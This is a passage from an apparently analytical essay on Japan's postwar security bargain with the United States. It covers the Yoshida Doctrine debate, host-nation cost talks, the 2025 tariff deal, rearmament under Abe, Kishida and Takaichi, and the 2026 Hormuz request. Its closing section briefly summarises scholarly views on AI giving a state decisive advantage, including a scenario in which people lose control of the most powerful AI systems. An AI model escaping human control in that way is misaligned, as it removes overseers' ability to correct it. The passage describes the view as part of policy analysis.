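Takeda and Muto's total is much less certain. About half of it comes from an assumed fall in Japanese shares, bonds and the yen, and most of the rest from lost trade and more expensive energy. Their equipment list includes aircraft carriers, fighters and satellites but no nuclear weapons, which Japan might want without the American nuclear umbrella.

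West Germany spent 3 per cent of its national product on defence in the 1980s, even though it was also under American protection. Matching that would have cost Japan about another 2 per cent of national product each year. The ¥887 billion that Ono counts is about 0.15 per cent of Japan's GDP, so the bases would have to be worth many times what Japan spends on them to close the gap. They may be, since the United States could not easily replace Yokosuka or Kadena at any price, but nobody has put a convincing value on them. On money alone, the charge of free-riding is fair for the Cold War, though American governments had accepted the arrangement and benefited from it.

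### The talks on a new agreement

President Trump has pressed the charge harder than any of his predecessors. In November 2019 his first administration asked Japan to quadruple its contribution, according to *Splitting the Check*, an American paper on the alliance. CBS News put the reported figure at $8 billion a year and said that Trump had apparently threatened to withdraw American troops. Japan waited and, as Olson and Zeckhauser would have predicted, the Biden administration settled in 2022 for $8.6 billion over five years, an increase of about 8 per cent.

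That agreement expires at the end of March 2027. Trump reportedly raised the subject again during tariff talks in April 2025, but Defense Minister Nakatani Gen saw "no reason" to change the deal before it ran out, according to The Japan Times' *Japan defense chief says 'no reason' to change current U.S. troop deal* (2025).

Talks on a successor agreement began in July 2026. In November the Kyodo news agency reported that the United States wanted more than ¥3 trillion for fiscal 2027 to 2031, according to Yeni Safak's *US demands Japan nearly triple troop-hosting costs to over $19B from 2027*. The current five-year total is about ¥1.06 trillion. Tokyo was considering about ¥1.5 trillion. Even that would exceed the record, which Digi24's *SUA cer Japoniei să îşi tripleze contribuţia la întreţinerea forţelor americane* gives as ¥1.35 trillion for 1996–2000. The Bulgarian news site Actualno noted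 that neither government had confirmed the figures. Both governments wanted an agreement by the end of the year.

Japan's reported offer of ¥1.5 trillion is less generous in dollars because the yen has weakened since 2022. It is now worth about $9.5 billion, only a tenth more than the last agreement was worth when the Diet approved it. Some of the money would strengthen American bases against attack, for instance by moving functions underground. Japan has its own interest in that work, which may make a larger sum easier to accept.

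According to Oh in *日, 트럼프 압박에 주일미군 분담금 1.4배 증액 검토*, the Asahi newspaper reported that Tokyo considered some increase in its share of the cost of US forces in Japan unavoidable. Washington was also pressing its allies to raise their defence budgets, so Japan faced pressure to spend more on both.

### Tariffs and the $550 billion pledge

Japan's larger financial commitment has come through trade negotiations. In July 2025 Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States through 2029. In exchange, Trump lowered a threatened general tariff from 25 per cent to 15 per cent and the tariff on Japanese cars from 27.5 per cent to 15 per cent. Under a memorandum signed that September, the American president chooses the projects, and the United States can raise tariffs if Japan declines to fund them.

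The $550 billion figure overstates what Japan is giving. Its trade negotiator, Akazawa Ryosei, has said that only 1 or 2 per cent will be actual capital and the rest loans and guarantees, according to TRT World's *US, Japan announce first tranche of $550B in investments*. That would be $5.5 billion to $11 billion, and Japan expects a return on it. But Japanese public lenders would carry much of the risk on projects that the US government had picked.

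By July 2026 Japan and the United States had agreed on $109 billion of projects, a fifth of the $550 billion total. UNN's *Japan will invest $550 billion in the U.S* describes a first package of $36 billion, mainly for oil, gas and raw materials, and a second of $73 billion for nuclear and gas-fired power. Stan (2026), in *Japan says progress made on $550B pact*, reports that the two countries were negotiating a third package in September and that Akazawa expected artificial intelligence and chips to feature prominently in it.

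In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law used to impose the general tariffs did not permit them. The administration replaced them with tariffs under another law, which allowed them only until 24 July. Japan still kept to its side of the deal. After talks in Washington in September, Akazawa said the United States had confirmed that it would not add tariffs beyond those in the agreement.

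These demands test the economic half of the bargain. Japan could accept military dependence partly because the alliance gave it access to the American market. The United States is now charging for that access through tariffs, as Nixon did for a few months with his import surcharge of 1971.

Japan's need for American protection probably weakened its position in the trade talks. China, which has no such protection to lose, answered the tariffs of 2025 with its own tariffs and with limits on rare earth exports, while Japan did not retaliate. China also had more to retaliate with, so the comparison is not conclusive. But being an ally did not earn Japan an exemption, nor did it help South Korea, whose tariffs Trump threatened to raise in January 2026 because it was "not living up to" its own $350 billion investment deal.

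US tariffs cost Japan's six largest carmakers ¥2.4 trillion in operating profit in fiscal 2025, according to *日美关税协议达成1年* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha that is hostile to the US–Japan tariff deal. This loss is about eleven times Japan's yearly host-nation support and about four times what the United States reportedly now wants for its troops.

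## Whether the Yoshida Doctrine was a strategy or a later label

The phrase "Yoshida Doctrine" became familiar partly because defenders of Japan's small defence budget answered the charge of free-riding by calling the policy a strategy. Yoshida died ten years before anyone used the term. He clearly planned parts of the policy, such as offering bases to end the occupation. But he probably meant Japan's light armament to be temporary, and it became a lasting policy only under his successors.

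### How the policy got its name

When Yoshida fell in 1954, many Japanese thought him dictatorial, secretive and contemptuous of ordinary people, according to Miyagi (2015). His own circle did not expect to return to power. Miyazawa Kiichi, who became prime minister in 1991, had been Ikeda's aide in the talks with the Americans. He published his recollections of the talks in 1956 because he felt his work was over.

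Yoshida's reputation recovered in the 1960s, when Ikeda and Sato governed and the economy boomed. In 1964 Kosaka, then an associate professor at Kyoto University, published an essay in Yoshida's favour. According to Nakanishi's study of Yoshida's diplomacy, *敗戦国の外交戦略* (2003), Kosaka argued that Yoshida had accepted Japan's complete military defeat and tried to win back some of the loss through diplomacy. Yoshida put economic aims ahead of military power and sought the friendship of the United States and Britain. Kosaka did not call this a doctrine, and the three-point definition usually credited to him comes from a 1989 essay.

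Nishihara coined the name in 1977, in answer to critics who said that Japan had no diplomatic strategy. He replied that Yoshida had developed one and later leaders of the ruling party had inherited it, whether or not the Foreign Ministry admitted it. His version, which differed from Kosaka's, consisted of expanding overseas markets, especially in Asia, keeping defence spending to a minimum, and staying out of international political disputes, according to *Deconstructing the ‘Yoshida Doctrine’* (Hoshiro, 2022). Hoshiro suspects that the Fukuda Doctrine suggested the word "doctrine".

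American pressure then made the idea politically useful. In 1981 Representative Stephen Neal proposed that Japan pay the United States 2 per cent of its national product as a "security tax". In Japan, the diplomat Okazaki Hisahiko and other "military realists" wanted stronger armed forces. The political scientist Nagai Yonosuke debated Okazaki in the magazine *Chuo Koron* in 1984, published an essay called "The Yoshida Doctrine Forever" that year, and set out his case in a book in 1985.

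Nagai argued that keeping defence to a minimum was realistic, and that Japan's economic miracle would not have happened if the country had built an arms industry with American aid in the 1950s. Hoshiro objects that Nagai based this on the American recession of the early 1980s rather than a systematic study. Nagai also conceded that Yoshida had not opposed rearmament and that the doctrine did not reflect his personal views. This concession does little harm to Nagai's case for keeping the policy, but it weakens the claim that Yoshida designed it.

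Soeya (2008), in *Reexamining Yoshida's Diplomatic Choices*, separates the "Yoshida Line" from the Yoshida Doctrine. The line was the combination of the peace constitution and the security treaty, which Japan acquired during the occupation. Analysts "elevated" it to a doctrine from the late 1970s, when foreigners accused Japan of free-riding and having no strategy. In Soeya's view, these analysts took Japan's dependence on the United States for granted, or even treated it as the source of Japan's success, so they did not answer the nationalists' complaint that the country lacked autonomy.

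Hoshiro makes a narrower objection to the word "doctrine". American foreign policy doctrines, from Monroe's in 1823 to George W. Bush's in 2002, nearly all began with a leader's clear public statement. Yoshida's government never announced the three points of his supposed doctrine. This is a good reason to avoid the word, but it does not show that Yoshida had no strategy, because he was secretly offering bases and had strong reason not to publish one.

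### The case for a deliberate strategy

The historians John Dower and Kenneth Pyle and the political scientist Richard Samuels all treat Yoshida's choices as important and purposeful, though they did not necessarily admire them. Sugita lists Dower and Pyle among the scholars who praise Yoshida's foresight, but Nakanishi describes Dower's 1979 biography as hostile to Kosaka's reappraisal and says Pyle used "Yoshida Doctrine" as a criticism, for a selfish mercantilism that left the costs of international order to others. In a review of later books by Pyle and Samuels, Pempel writes that Pyle shows Japanese elites pursuing wealth and power from the nineteenth century onwards by adapting pragmatically to changes abroad. Samuels pays more attention to the shifting coalitions of political rivals at home.

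Yoshida's main decisions fitted together. He offered the United States the bases it most wanted, delayed the large army it wanted less, and backed the officials who kept scarce capital for civilian industry. To prepare for the peace talks, he had groups of diplomatic and military experts meet at his official residence from about 1950, and the Foreign Ministry used their conclusions in its plans. This information comes from a record compiled by Nishimura Kumao, the treaty official who defended the 1951 agreements in the Diet. Nakanishi warns that the record is Nishimura's own arrangement of the material rather than the original files.

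Nakanishi thinks Yoshida's main goal was the political one of ending Japan's status as a defeated enemy. Economic recovery served that goal, as did containing communism through policing, prosperity and propaganda. Judged by that goal, the policy has an impressive record. Besides entering GATT and regaining Okinawa, Japan joined the United Nations in 1956 and the OECD, a group of advanced economies, in 1964. Even Yoshida's enemies Hatoyama and Kishi advanced this goal. Hatoyama restored relations with Moscow, which opened the way to the United Nations, and Kishi settled reparations with Indonesia.

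But the results alone cannot prove that Yoshida planned them. Nakanishi himself concludes that the international situation mattered far more than the skill of Yoshida or his successors. The Cold War made the United States want a prosperous and respectable Japan, and made it easier for a country with few weapons to be useful.

### Sugita's case for American consent

Sugita argues that a defeated and occupied country could not have carried out such a policy against American wishes. The policy was possible because it served American interests, or at least because Washington acquiesced in it. American officials distrusted Japan, so they preferred their own bases to a large Japanese army that might become independent of the United States. Acheson told the British ambassador that the security treaty protected other countries from renewed Japanese aggression as well as Japan from the communists.

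Fear of Japanese neutralism also restrained Washington. In February 1952 Truman approved advice that "every effort should be made" to keep American troops and the security arrangements from becoming an issue in Japanese politics. Forcing Japan to build a large army would have made that hard. Sugita concludes that Japan's weakness was its best asset. He accepts that the Japanese bargained shrewdly, but only within limits set by the United States.

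The word "acquiesced" covers both what Washington wanted, which was the bases and Japan's economic recovery, and what it merely tolerated, which was a much smaller Japanese army than it had asked for. Hoshiro cites research that makes Japan's resistance to a larger army look less successful. By the time of Ikeda's talks with Robertson in October 1953, the Eisenhower administration had decided not to increase the pressure on Japan, but it was still reviewing the policy and did not tell the Japanese.

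Even so, American officials would have liked more Japanese troops, and they held back partly because they feared how Japanese voters would react, a fear Yoshida had encouraged for years. Sugita is right that Japan needed American consent, but Japanese bargaining helped to secure it.

### Whether American protection kept Japan's forces small

Hoshiro also questions whether the alliance explains Japan's low defence spending. Military spending exceeded 2 per cent of GDP only under Yoshida and in the first half of Hatoyama's government. It peaked in 1954, when Japan had one of the largest American garrisons in the world, and fell under the rivals who had called for rearmament. But about half of the spending under Yoshida was Japan's contribution to the cost of American forces, so the total overstates what he spent on Japan's own forces. Spending later fell partly because those American troops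 left.

Hoshiro then compares countries around the world between 1952 and 2000. His model predicts a country's military spending from its spending the year before, the size of its economy, its enemies' spending and several other factors. He uses it to test whether an American alliance or the presence of American troops affects that spending. In most versions of the model he finds no significant effect, and he concludes that the link between the alliance and light armament is unproven.

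"Unproven" is fair, but the results are too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Hoshiro used two lists of alliances. Because each year's spending depends heavily on the last, small yearly differences build up. On the first list, his basic estimate implies that an American ally would eventually spend about a third less than a similar country without the alliance:

−0.031 ÷ (1 − 0.925) ≈ −0.41, and e^(−0.41) ≈ 0.66

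The same calculation with the second list implies that it would spend about 50% more. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero. An average for all American allies is also weak evidence about an island country whose constitution bans war potential.

Hoshiro also doubts that light armament caused Japan's growth, because the government kept its budgets tight instead of investing the savings. But he accepts that the resulting surpluses added to the money available for industry in the 1960s.

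### What Yoshida intended

In his speech at the signing of the security treaty in September 1951, reproduced in *60年前的一幕*, Yoshida said an independent Japan "must assume full responsibility" for safeguarding its liberty and independence. He said it needed American protection because it was still unprepared. He had reason to say this to Americans, whose Senate expected allies to help defend themselves, so the speech alone is weak evidence of his intentions.

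Yoshida's later writings are more useful. In his memoirs he explained that he had wanted American troops partly because Japan could not afford to spend a large share of its budget on rearmament. He also recalled telling Dulles that rearmament was "neither possible nor desirable", though his government secretly promised the Americans a new force. According to Hoshiro, even the leaders of Yoshida's party did not know about the promise. The memoirs are therefore a poor guide to the negotiations, and they helped create the story that he had simply refused to rearm.

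In *Sekai to Nippon* (The World and Japan), published in 1963, Yoshida questioned whether the policy should continue and wrote that he had come to have doubts about the state of Japan's defences. In office he had wanted to leave defence mainly to the United States while Japan recovered, but Japan no longer needed foreign aid and could now help poorer countries. He thought the time for relying on another country's strength was passing. He wrote this in hindsight, but it agrees with the 1951 speech, and by 1963 he no longer had to win support for a treaty.

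Nishikawa, of the Institute for Peace Policies in Tokyo, calls light armament an expedient that later generations presented as a national strategy. Prime Minister Nakasone used the same point politically in February 1985, when he defended his wish to drop the 1 per cent ceiling on defence spending by telling a Diet committee that Yoshida would have praised him.

Yoshida was also less inclined to stay out of international disputes than Nishihara's definition suggests. Inoue Masaya describes a December 1951 letter to Dulles in which Yoshida proposed sending people into China through trade to encourage an anti-communist movement. Japanese minesweepers also worked secretly off Korea for about two months from October 1950. They cleared 27 mines, but one ship sank, killing one man and injuring 18. The minesweeping shows little about Yoshida's own preferences, however, because Japan was still under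 occupation.

### How much choice he had

Yoshida told the Diet in November 1949 that a peace with all of Japan's former enemies would be best, but that Japan had no choice. Miyagi nevertheless lists several options that Japanese officials and politicians considered. The Foreign Ministry studied permanent neutrality, and others looked to the United Nations for protection. In September 1947 Ashida, then foreign minister, gave an American general a memorandum that proposed a special agreement with the United States and a stronger Japanese police. Under this proposal, American troops would be stationed in Japan only in emergencies.

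Washington would hardly have accepted Ashida's plan after 1950, when it wanted unrestricted use of bases throughout Japan. Yoshida had more freedom over Japan's own forces. Miyagi cites the historian Kusunoki Ayako, who argues that relying on a superpower for defence was not unusual in the nuclear age, but that Yoshida's insistence on gradual rearmament was his own choice. That choice is the best argument for giving him personal credit. A prime minister who shared Hatoyama's views in 1951 might well have accepted a larger army, and Dulles would have welcomed it.

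Hoshiro replies that the preferences of individual leaders made little difference in the 1950s, because American influence and tight budgets restricted every leader. Hatoyama and Kishi did give up most of their plans for rearmament once in office. But Yoshida had already set the size and structure of the forces they inherited, so their record does not show what would have happened without him.

### Ikeda and Sato's part

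In 2002, Nakajima Shingo's doctoral examiners at Keio University described the Yoshida Line as putting economic recovery first, building up defences gradually and maintaining the security treaty. "Gradually" fits Yoshida's intentions better than Kosaka's "low capacity for self-defense", because it implies that the forces would keep growing. Ikeda and Sato did enlarge them, though more slowly than the economy grew.

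Ikeda gave the policy a popular purpose with his plan to double incomes, and Sato added the non-nuclear principles and the limits on arms exports. Neither followed a complete plan left by Yoshida. In 1966, under Sato, the Foreign Ministry drafted a bill to let the SDF join United Nations peacekeeping missions, partly to ease the United States' burden in Asia. According to Murakami Tomoaki, pacifist public opinion defeated the bill. Japan stayed out of these missions because the government failed to get its policy accepted, although this later looked like a principle of staying out of foreign conflicts.

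Miyagi thinks people rediscovered Yoshida's choices in the 1960s because the alternatives had lost their appeal by then. That fits the evidence well, since Yoshida made the first decisions and Ikeda and Sato turned them into a lasting policy after the crisis of 1960. The dispute over authorship also affects accounts of later history. Hughes (2017) described an "Abe doctrine" as a possible break with Yoshida's, while Hoshiro (2022) thought the three points were still in place.

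### What another country could copy

If Sugita is right, the policy depended on more than Yoshida's skill. A protected state that wants to copy it by offering bases, delaying building an army and investing the savings also needs a protector that values bases more than allied troops and fears losing the state to a rival. A distant enemy also helps. South Korea had the same protector but wanted a larger army because its enemy was just across a land border.

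Japan probably needed American consent most at the beginning, when it was occupied and short of dollars. By the 1980s Japan was rich, the United States had relied on bases in Japan for more than thirty years, and Japan could keep its defence budget small despite complaints in Congress. A state that wanted to copy the policy would first have to become as useful to its protector. Japan had time to do so because the United States had let the arrangement begin.

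## From Abe to Takaichi: the security shift of 2013–2026

Between the Gulf War and Abe's return to office in December 2012, Japan sent its forces further abroad but kept them out of combat. Under the peacekeeping law of 1992, SDF engineers repaired roads and bridges in Cambodia. New defence guidelines in 1997 settled part of what the 1978 guidelines had left open. In a crisis in "areas surrounding Japan", Japan would provide American forces with supplies, transport and repairs but would not fight. After 2001, Japanese naval ships refuelled American and other warships in the Indian Ocean during the war in Afghanistan. From 2004 to 2006, about 600 Japanese soldiers at a time did reconstruction work in southern Iraq, while Dutch, British and Australian troops provided security. Defence spending stayed at about 1 per cent of GDP throughout.

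### The strategies of 2013 and 2022

On 17 December 2013 Abe's cabinet adopted Japan's first National Security Strategy. It replaced a short list of principles that had been the government's basic defence policy since 1957. *Rethinking Japan's National Defense*, a Nippon.com article, traces the idea of "proactive pacifism" to this period. Its supporters thought Japan should help maintain an international order that benefited it instead of leaving security to others. Abe later relaxed the rules on arms exports and collective self-defence but raised the defence budget only slowly.

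Defence spending rose much faster under Kishida. On 16 December 2022, ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, his cabinet adopted Japan's three current security documents. The National Security Strategy covers overall policy, the National Defense Strategy covers how Japan would defend itself, and the Defense Buildup Program lists weapons and funding for five years. The programme provided ¥43 trillion for fiscal 2023 to 2027, up from ¥27.5 trillion in the previous plan, according to Daily Sabah's *Japan mulls rising defense spending to over $500B for 5 years*. Defence and related spending, which includes research and infrastructure, was to reach 2 per cent of GDP by fiscal 2027.

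The biggest military change was "counterstrike capability", the ability to hit missile sites and other targets on an enemy's territory. Japan planned to spend about ¥5 trillion on long-range missiles, including American Tomahawks and an improved version of its own Type-12 anti-ship missile, according to TRT World's *What is Japan's new national security strategy?* The improved Type-12 has a range of about 1,000 kilometres.

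Japanese governments had held since 1956 that such strikes were lawful as a last resort, so Kishida did not need to reinterpret the constitution to buy the weapons. His government said Japan could strike when there were signs of an imminent attack. Experts cited by TRT World said Japan would find it extremely difficult to do this without being blamed for striking first. They also expected Japan to rely heavily on the United States for the intelligence needed to aim the missiles.

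### Takaichi's majority and the early revision

Takaichi Sanae, who regards Abe as her mentor, became prime minister in October 2025. Komeito, a cautious partner on defence, left the coalition after 26 years, and the more hawkish Japan Innovation Party replaced it. In November Takaichi said that a Chinese use of force against Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the condition the 2015 laws set for fighting in another country's defence. China reacted furiously. On 8 February 2026 her party won 316 of the 465 seats in the lower house, according to the newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed.

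Her government also reached the 2 per cent target two years early, with about ¥11 trillion in fiscal 2025, as Jiji Press' *New Takaichi Cabinet Faces Defense-Related Challenges* reports. But that target is based on GDP in fiscal 2022, which was about ¥560 trillion. The ¥11 trillion is only 1.6 per cent of GDP for the current fiscal year, which should be about ¥690 trillion.

Japan had planned to revise the three documents in 2027, but Takaichi brought the work forward. *Rethinking Japan's National Defense* gives China's military growth as the main reason. China's official defence budget has risen by ¥15.4 trillion since 2022 and Japan's by ¥3.6 trillion. Takaichi's government also cites North Korea's missiles, closer ties between Russia, China and North Korea, and the use of drones in Ukraine.

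The revised documents will emphasise "denial", which means convincing an enemy that it would lose too much by invading. According to *Japan to Feature Denial Capabilities in Security Documents* (2026), the government wants factories to expand weapons production in peacetime so that the SDF could keep fighting in a long war, and it plans for warfare with drones and AI. Japan Today's *Japan eyes stronger denial capabilities with U.S. under defense policy* cites government sources who told the Kyodo agency that Japan would develop these capabilities in coordination with the United States.

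The cabinet has not yet approved the new documents. It aims to do so on 18 December, according to Japanese reports relayed by Chinese state television on 4 December. China's Foreign Ministry opposes the whole revision. Its spokesman said on 5 November that the plans revealed an agenda to speed up "remilitarization", according to Global Times' *Japan pushes for substantial increase in defense spending*.

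### The argument over money

The largest open question is how much to spend in the five years from April 2027. The Defense Ministry asked for as much as ¥80 trillion, which a senior Finance Ministry official called "astronomical", according to Jiji Press. The Finance Ministry wanted a total between ¥50 trillion and ¥60 trillion. In November the government was considering about ¥56 trillion. According to a summary of a report in the *Sankei* newspaper, Defense Minister Koizumi Shinjiro and the SDF's top officer went to Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara on 23 November to object that this amount would hamper operations.

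The amount under consideration then rose to about ¥70 trillion, as Takemoto reported for Reuters on 3 December in *5年間の防衛費70兆円前後視野、政府が増額調整＝関係者*. Kihara said the same day that nothing had been decided, according to HotNews.ro's *Japonia pregătește un buget uriaș pentru apărare*.

The Trump administration wants its allies to spend 3.5 per cent of GDP on defence and, separately, to provide more host-nation support. The last column of the table compares one-fifth of each total with a GDP of ¥690 trillion. The comparison is rough because GDP will change and press reports do not always separate defence from related spending.

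| Five-year total (¥ trillion) | Where the figure comes from | Yearly average as a share of GDP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 59 | Finance Ministry | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| About 56 | Government plan in November | 1.6 |
| About 60 | Government's working figure in mid-November | 1.7 |
| 67 | Two groups of LDP members, 30 November | 1.9 |
| About 70 | Government's working figure on 3 December | 2.0 |
| Up to 80 | Defense Ministry | 2.3 |
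| About 121 | American request, if Japan met it every year | 3.5 |

Even the Defense Ministry's highest figure is therefore far below what Washington wants. The government may narrow the gap by counting more kinds of spending as defence. The *Sankei* report describes a plan to raise defence and related spending, including some spending on AI and energy, to about 3 per cent of GDP by fiscal 2031. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Administration Eyes 5-Year Defense Budget of 70 T. Yen*, published on 5 December, reports proposals to include the coast guard and economic security in the five-year total.

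The weak yen also makes the increase look larger than it is, because Japan buys many of its weapons abroad. The ¥43 trillion plan was worth about $320 billion when Kishida's cabinet adopted it in 2022, and ¥70 trillion is now worth about $439 billion. That is a rise of 63 per cent in yen but only 37 per cent in dollars. A ¥50 trillion plan would now be worth slightly less in dollars than the 2022 plan was then.

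Takaichi is reluctant to raise taxes for defence. She plans to cut the consumption tax on food from 8 per cent to 1 per cent, which would cost about ¥5 trillion a year, according to 세계일보's *日, 향후 5년 방위비 60조엔으로 조율*. Over five years that comes to ¥25 trillion, close to the difference between the current defence plan and a ¥70 trillion one. Jiji Press reported that members of her expert panel agreed on 27 October that Japan had to spend more, but some wanted a source of money other than borrowing, and one said higher taxes were an option. As in the early 1950s, the Finance Ministry is the main obstacle to faster rearmament, although it is now arguing over the size of the increase.

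### Admitting nuclear weapons

Kishida's 2022 strategy reaffirmed the three non-nuclear principles. In a 2024 book, Takaichi wrote that this passage would become an "impediment". She objects to the third principle, which bars nuclear weapons from entering Japan, because she considers it unrealistic for a country that relies on American nuclear weapons for protection. As prime minister she has been more careful, and she told the Diet in November 2025 that she stood by the principles. On 14 October 2026, however, she indicated that their wording in the new documents might change, according to RYT9's *ทาคาอิจิ ส่งซิกอาจปรับแก้ถ้อยคำในหลักปลอดอาวุธนิวเคลียร์ 3 ประการ*.

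Japanese media reported in November that the government wanted an emergency exception to the principle against allowing nuclear weapons into Japan. It would let nuclear-armed American ships call temporarily at Japanese ports if Japan could not otherwise defend itself, according to Blueconomy's *Giappone, il governo accelera sulla revisione dei principi non nucleari*. The Japan Innovation Party has asked for a "realistic" look at the principle, citing possible visits by American submarines with cruise missiles. Kyodo also reported plans for an exception, according to the Taiwanese site Newtalk.

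The government already claims some of this freedom. In March 2010 Foreign Minister Okada, who had just published the inquiry into the secret agreements, told the Diet that in such an emergency the government of the day would have to decide and stake its survival on the decision. Every later government has kept to his answer. A written exception would therefore change Japan's public commitment more than its options. The government would also be dealing openly with the port calls that Kishi's government and its successors concealed.

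Qazinform's *Japan may consider review of 3 nonnuclear principles* reports that Komeito, now in opposition, has urged Takaichi not to change the three nonnuclear principles, and that some members of the government also oppose a change. Opponents point out that Japan is the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack. The military need for an exception is doubtful, since American submarines can deter an attack without entering a Japanese port.

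The outcome was still undecided in early December. On December 4, Chinese television relayed reports that the expert panel was likely to call the principles an important part of Japan's defensive policy, while noting that some people wanted to discuss the third principle.

### Amending the constitution

With 316 seats, the LDP alone has more than two-thirds of the lower house. To amend Article 9, it also needs two-thirds of the upper house, which the February election did not change and where the LDP and its partner are well short. A referendum would have to follow. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed therefore goes too far in describing Takaichi as able to amend the article, though opinion polls show growing support for changing it.

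*Japan's security policy under Prime Minister Takaichi* (2026), a paper by the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, calls constitutional revision Takaichi's most ambitious goal and lists its success among the major uncertainties. She wants the constitution to recognise Japan's armed forces, but the effect would depend on the wording. In 2017 Abe proposed keeping both paragraphs of Article 9 and adding a reference to the SDF, which might have left many of the existing limits in place. Deleting the second paragraph would remove the ban on war potential.

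### The request for warships in the Strait of Hormuz

Takaichi relied on those limits in March 2026. The United States and Israel were at war with Iran, which had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about 93 per cent of Japan's crude oil imports. On 14 March Trump called on Japan and other countries to send warships to protect tankers. Two days later Takaichi told the Diet that Japan had no plans to send any and was studying what it could do within its laws, according to Reuters' *Japan not planning Hormuz escort mission, says PM Takaichi*. On 18 March, the day before she met Trump in Washington, she said she would tell him what Japan could and could not do under Japanese law.

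She did so at the White House, and Trump nodded, according to Foreign Minister Motegi Toshimitsu in Jiji Press' *Motegi Hints at SDF Deployment for Hormuz Minesweeping*. Japan also offered to invest in Alaskan oil fields to help double their output. American officials later claimed that she had promised help from the SDF, which she denied.

Japan has three possible legal grounds for sending ships to the strait, and each had a problem:

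- The SDF can escort ships as a policing operation, as they do against pirates. Takaichi told the Diet that this would be difficult if the opponent was a state or something like one.
- They can clear mines that nobody is using any longer. As she explained in Jiji Press' *Japan to Mull Sending SDF Minesweepers Depending on Situation*, clearing mines during the fighting would count as combat against the country that had laid them.
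- They can fight if an attack on another country threatens Japan's survival. In 2015 the government itself had used mines in the Strait of Hormuz as an example. But Abe had also said that Japan would not use this power to help an ally that had struck first, according to Asia Today's *다카이치, 19일 방미 트럼프와 회담…호르무즈 자위대 파견 최대 쟁점*.

In April the LDP urged Takaichi to consider sending minesweepers once the fighting ended, as Japan had done in the Persian Gulf in 1991. The United States and Iran announced a peace deal in June. Japan joined European countries in declaring that they were ready to help clear mines, but Koizumi said on 16 June that the government had not decided whether to send the SDF, according to AFP's *Japan undecided on sending military to Hormuz* (2026).

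By August the American talks with Iran had stalled. In September Takaichi asked for countries that depend on the strait to be included in the negotiations (Massoud, *Japan's PM says talks on ending Hormuz crisis should include countries*, 2026). On 6 November the cabinet extended for a year an SDF mission that gathers information to protect Japanese shipping in the region (日本時事新聞, *中東の自衛隊3活動、1年延長を閣議決定*, 2026). Japan had apparently still sent no minesweepers by early December.

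Takaichi cited legal limits to keep Japanese ships out of a war and offered the Americans investment in oil, much as Yoshida had cited Article 9 to resist building a large army while giving the Americans bases. Citing legal limits also spared her from saying whether the American attack on Iran was justified, which would have been awkward either at home or in Washington.

But Takaichi had more freedom than Yoshida to give a different answer. Under the 2015 laws, her cabinet could have tried to argue that losing most of Japan's oil threatened the country's survival. That would have meant abandoning Abe's assurance and persuading the Diet, so the obstacle was political as well as legal. The law may not have decided the matter, since the United States was also quarrelling with its NATO allies over the war, and they have no Article 9. Still, Article 9 gave Takaichi a polite way to refuse. She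 wants to change it, so a future prime minister might not have that option.

### Whether the doctrine is over

Well before Takaichi took office, scholars disagreed about how much Japan's security policy had changed and why. *Japan's quest for a rules-based international order* (Tamaki, 2020) surveys their positions. Hughes, who wrote of an "Abe doctrine", thinks right-wing nationalism has pushed Japan towards a more assertive and autonomous military policy. Michael Green and Kenneth Pyle also see a transformation, but attribute it to threats from China and North Korea. Jennifer Lind, Andrew Oros and Richard Samuels think Japan has only updated its traditional strategies. Tamaki finds a substantial break in the 2010s, when Japan began to take responsibility for the region's security as well as its economy.

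Ishihara Yusuke of the National Institute for Defense Studies argued in Asia Times, soon after the 2022 documents, that the Yoshida Doctrine no longer explains Japanese strategy. Japan had limited its forces partly to reassure its neighbours while it was the region's largest economy. That reason weakened as Japan's relative power declined, and Japan dropped the 1 per cent ceiling and bought long-range missiles. But Ishihara also observes that while some Japanese policymakers used to imagine a future without the security treaty, nobody in government does now. In his view, a weaker Japan has no alternative to the United States when dealing with China.

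The two sides of the dispute define the doctrine differently, and his evidence supports both. If the doctrine means keeping small forces, it is ending, because Japan is buying missiles that can reach the Asian mainland and its leaders are arguing about how fast to increase a defense budget they once capped. Others define it as reliance on American protection, which has grown stronger. Even the new missiles may depend on American intelligence, and the government is planning its denial strategy with Washington.

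The economic side of the doctrine has changed too. Yoshida and Dodge thought arms production would take scarce capital from better uses. Takaichi's government now wants a "virtuous circle" in which defence spending and the economy strengthen each other. Its plans, which include a new public body to support arms makers and exports, are closer to what Keidanren wanted in 1952.

"Adapted" is the better description so far. Yoshida expected Japan to rearm once it had recovered, so a larger army does not by itself break with his policy. Hughes's claim about autonomy would be more convincing if Japan could find its own targets and use its missiles without American help. Takaichi has begun to strengthen Japan's intelligence services and wants a foreign intelligence agency modelled on the CIA or Britain's MI6, but building one that could replace American intelligence would take many years.

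## Whether the bargain could hold under a protector that leads in AI

Japan will probably need American intelligence to aim its new missiles, and in 2026 it began using American AI to look for weaknesses in its computer systems. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most capable models. Japan therefore buys a technology that may matter to both its safety and its income. Whether a bargain like Yoshida's could survive under these conditions depends heavily on how large the protector's lead in AI becomes.

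### What a decisive strategic advantage would be

A state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can "secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses this definition to study how the United States might reassure its adversaries.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the argument that AI could give a state such a position the "dominance doctrine". First, AI systems would take over most of the work of AI research. The country with the best systems would then improve them fastest, so even a small lead would grow until nobody could close it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. Second, the leader would apply its systems to military research and production. It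 might develop defences that stop nuclear missiles, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, or enormous swarms of drones.

Patell and Guest think it "not at all clear" that this is possible. The leader would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could bear, which against a nuclear power means destroying or stopping almost every warhead. Amadori and colleagues also describe a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to do much of people's work without letting one state overpower the rest. On a third view, people lose control of the most powerful systems, and no state wins. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody has built the systems in question.

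The American lead in 2026 is much smaller than this, and Chinese companies narrowed it over the previous year. Japan's experience in 2026 therefore shows how a protector with a moderate lead behaves, and is weaker evidence of how one with a decisive lead would behave.

### Japan's access to Claude Mythos, April to July 2026

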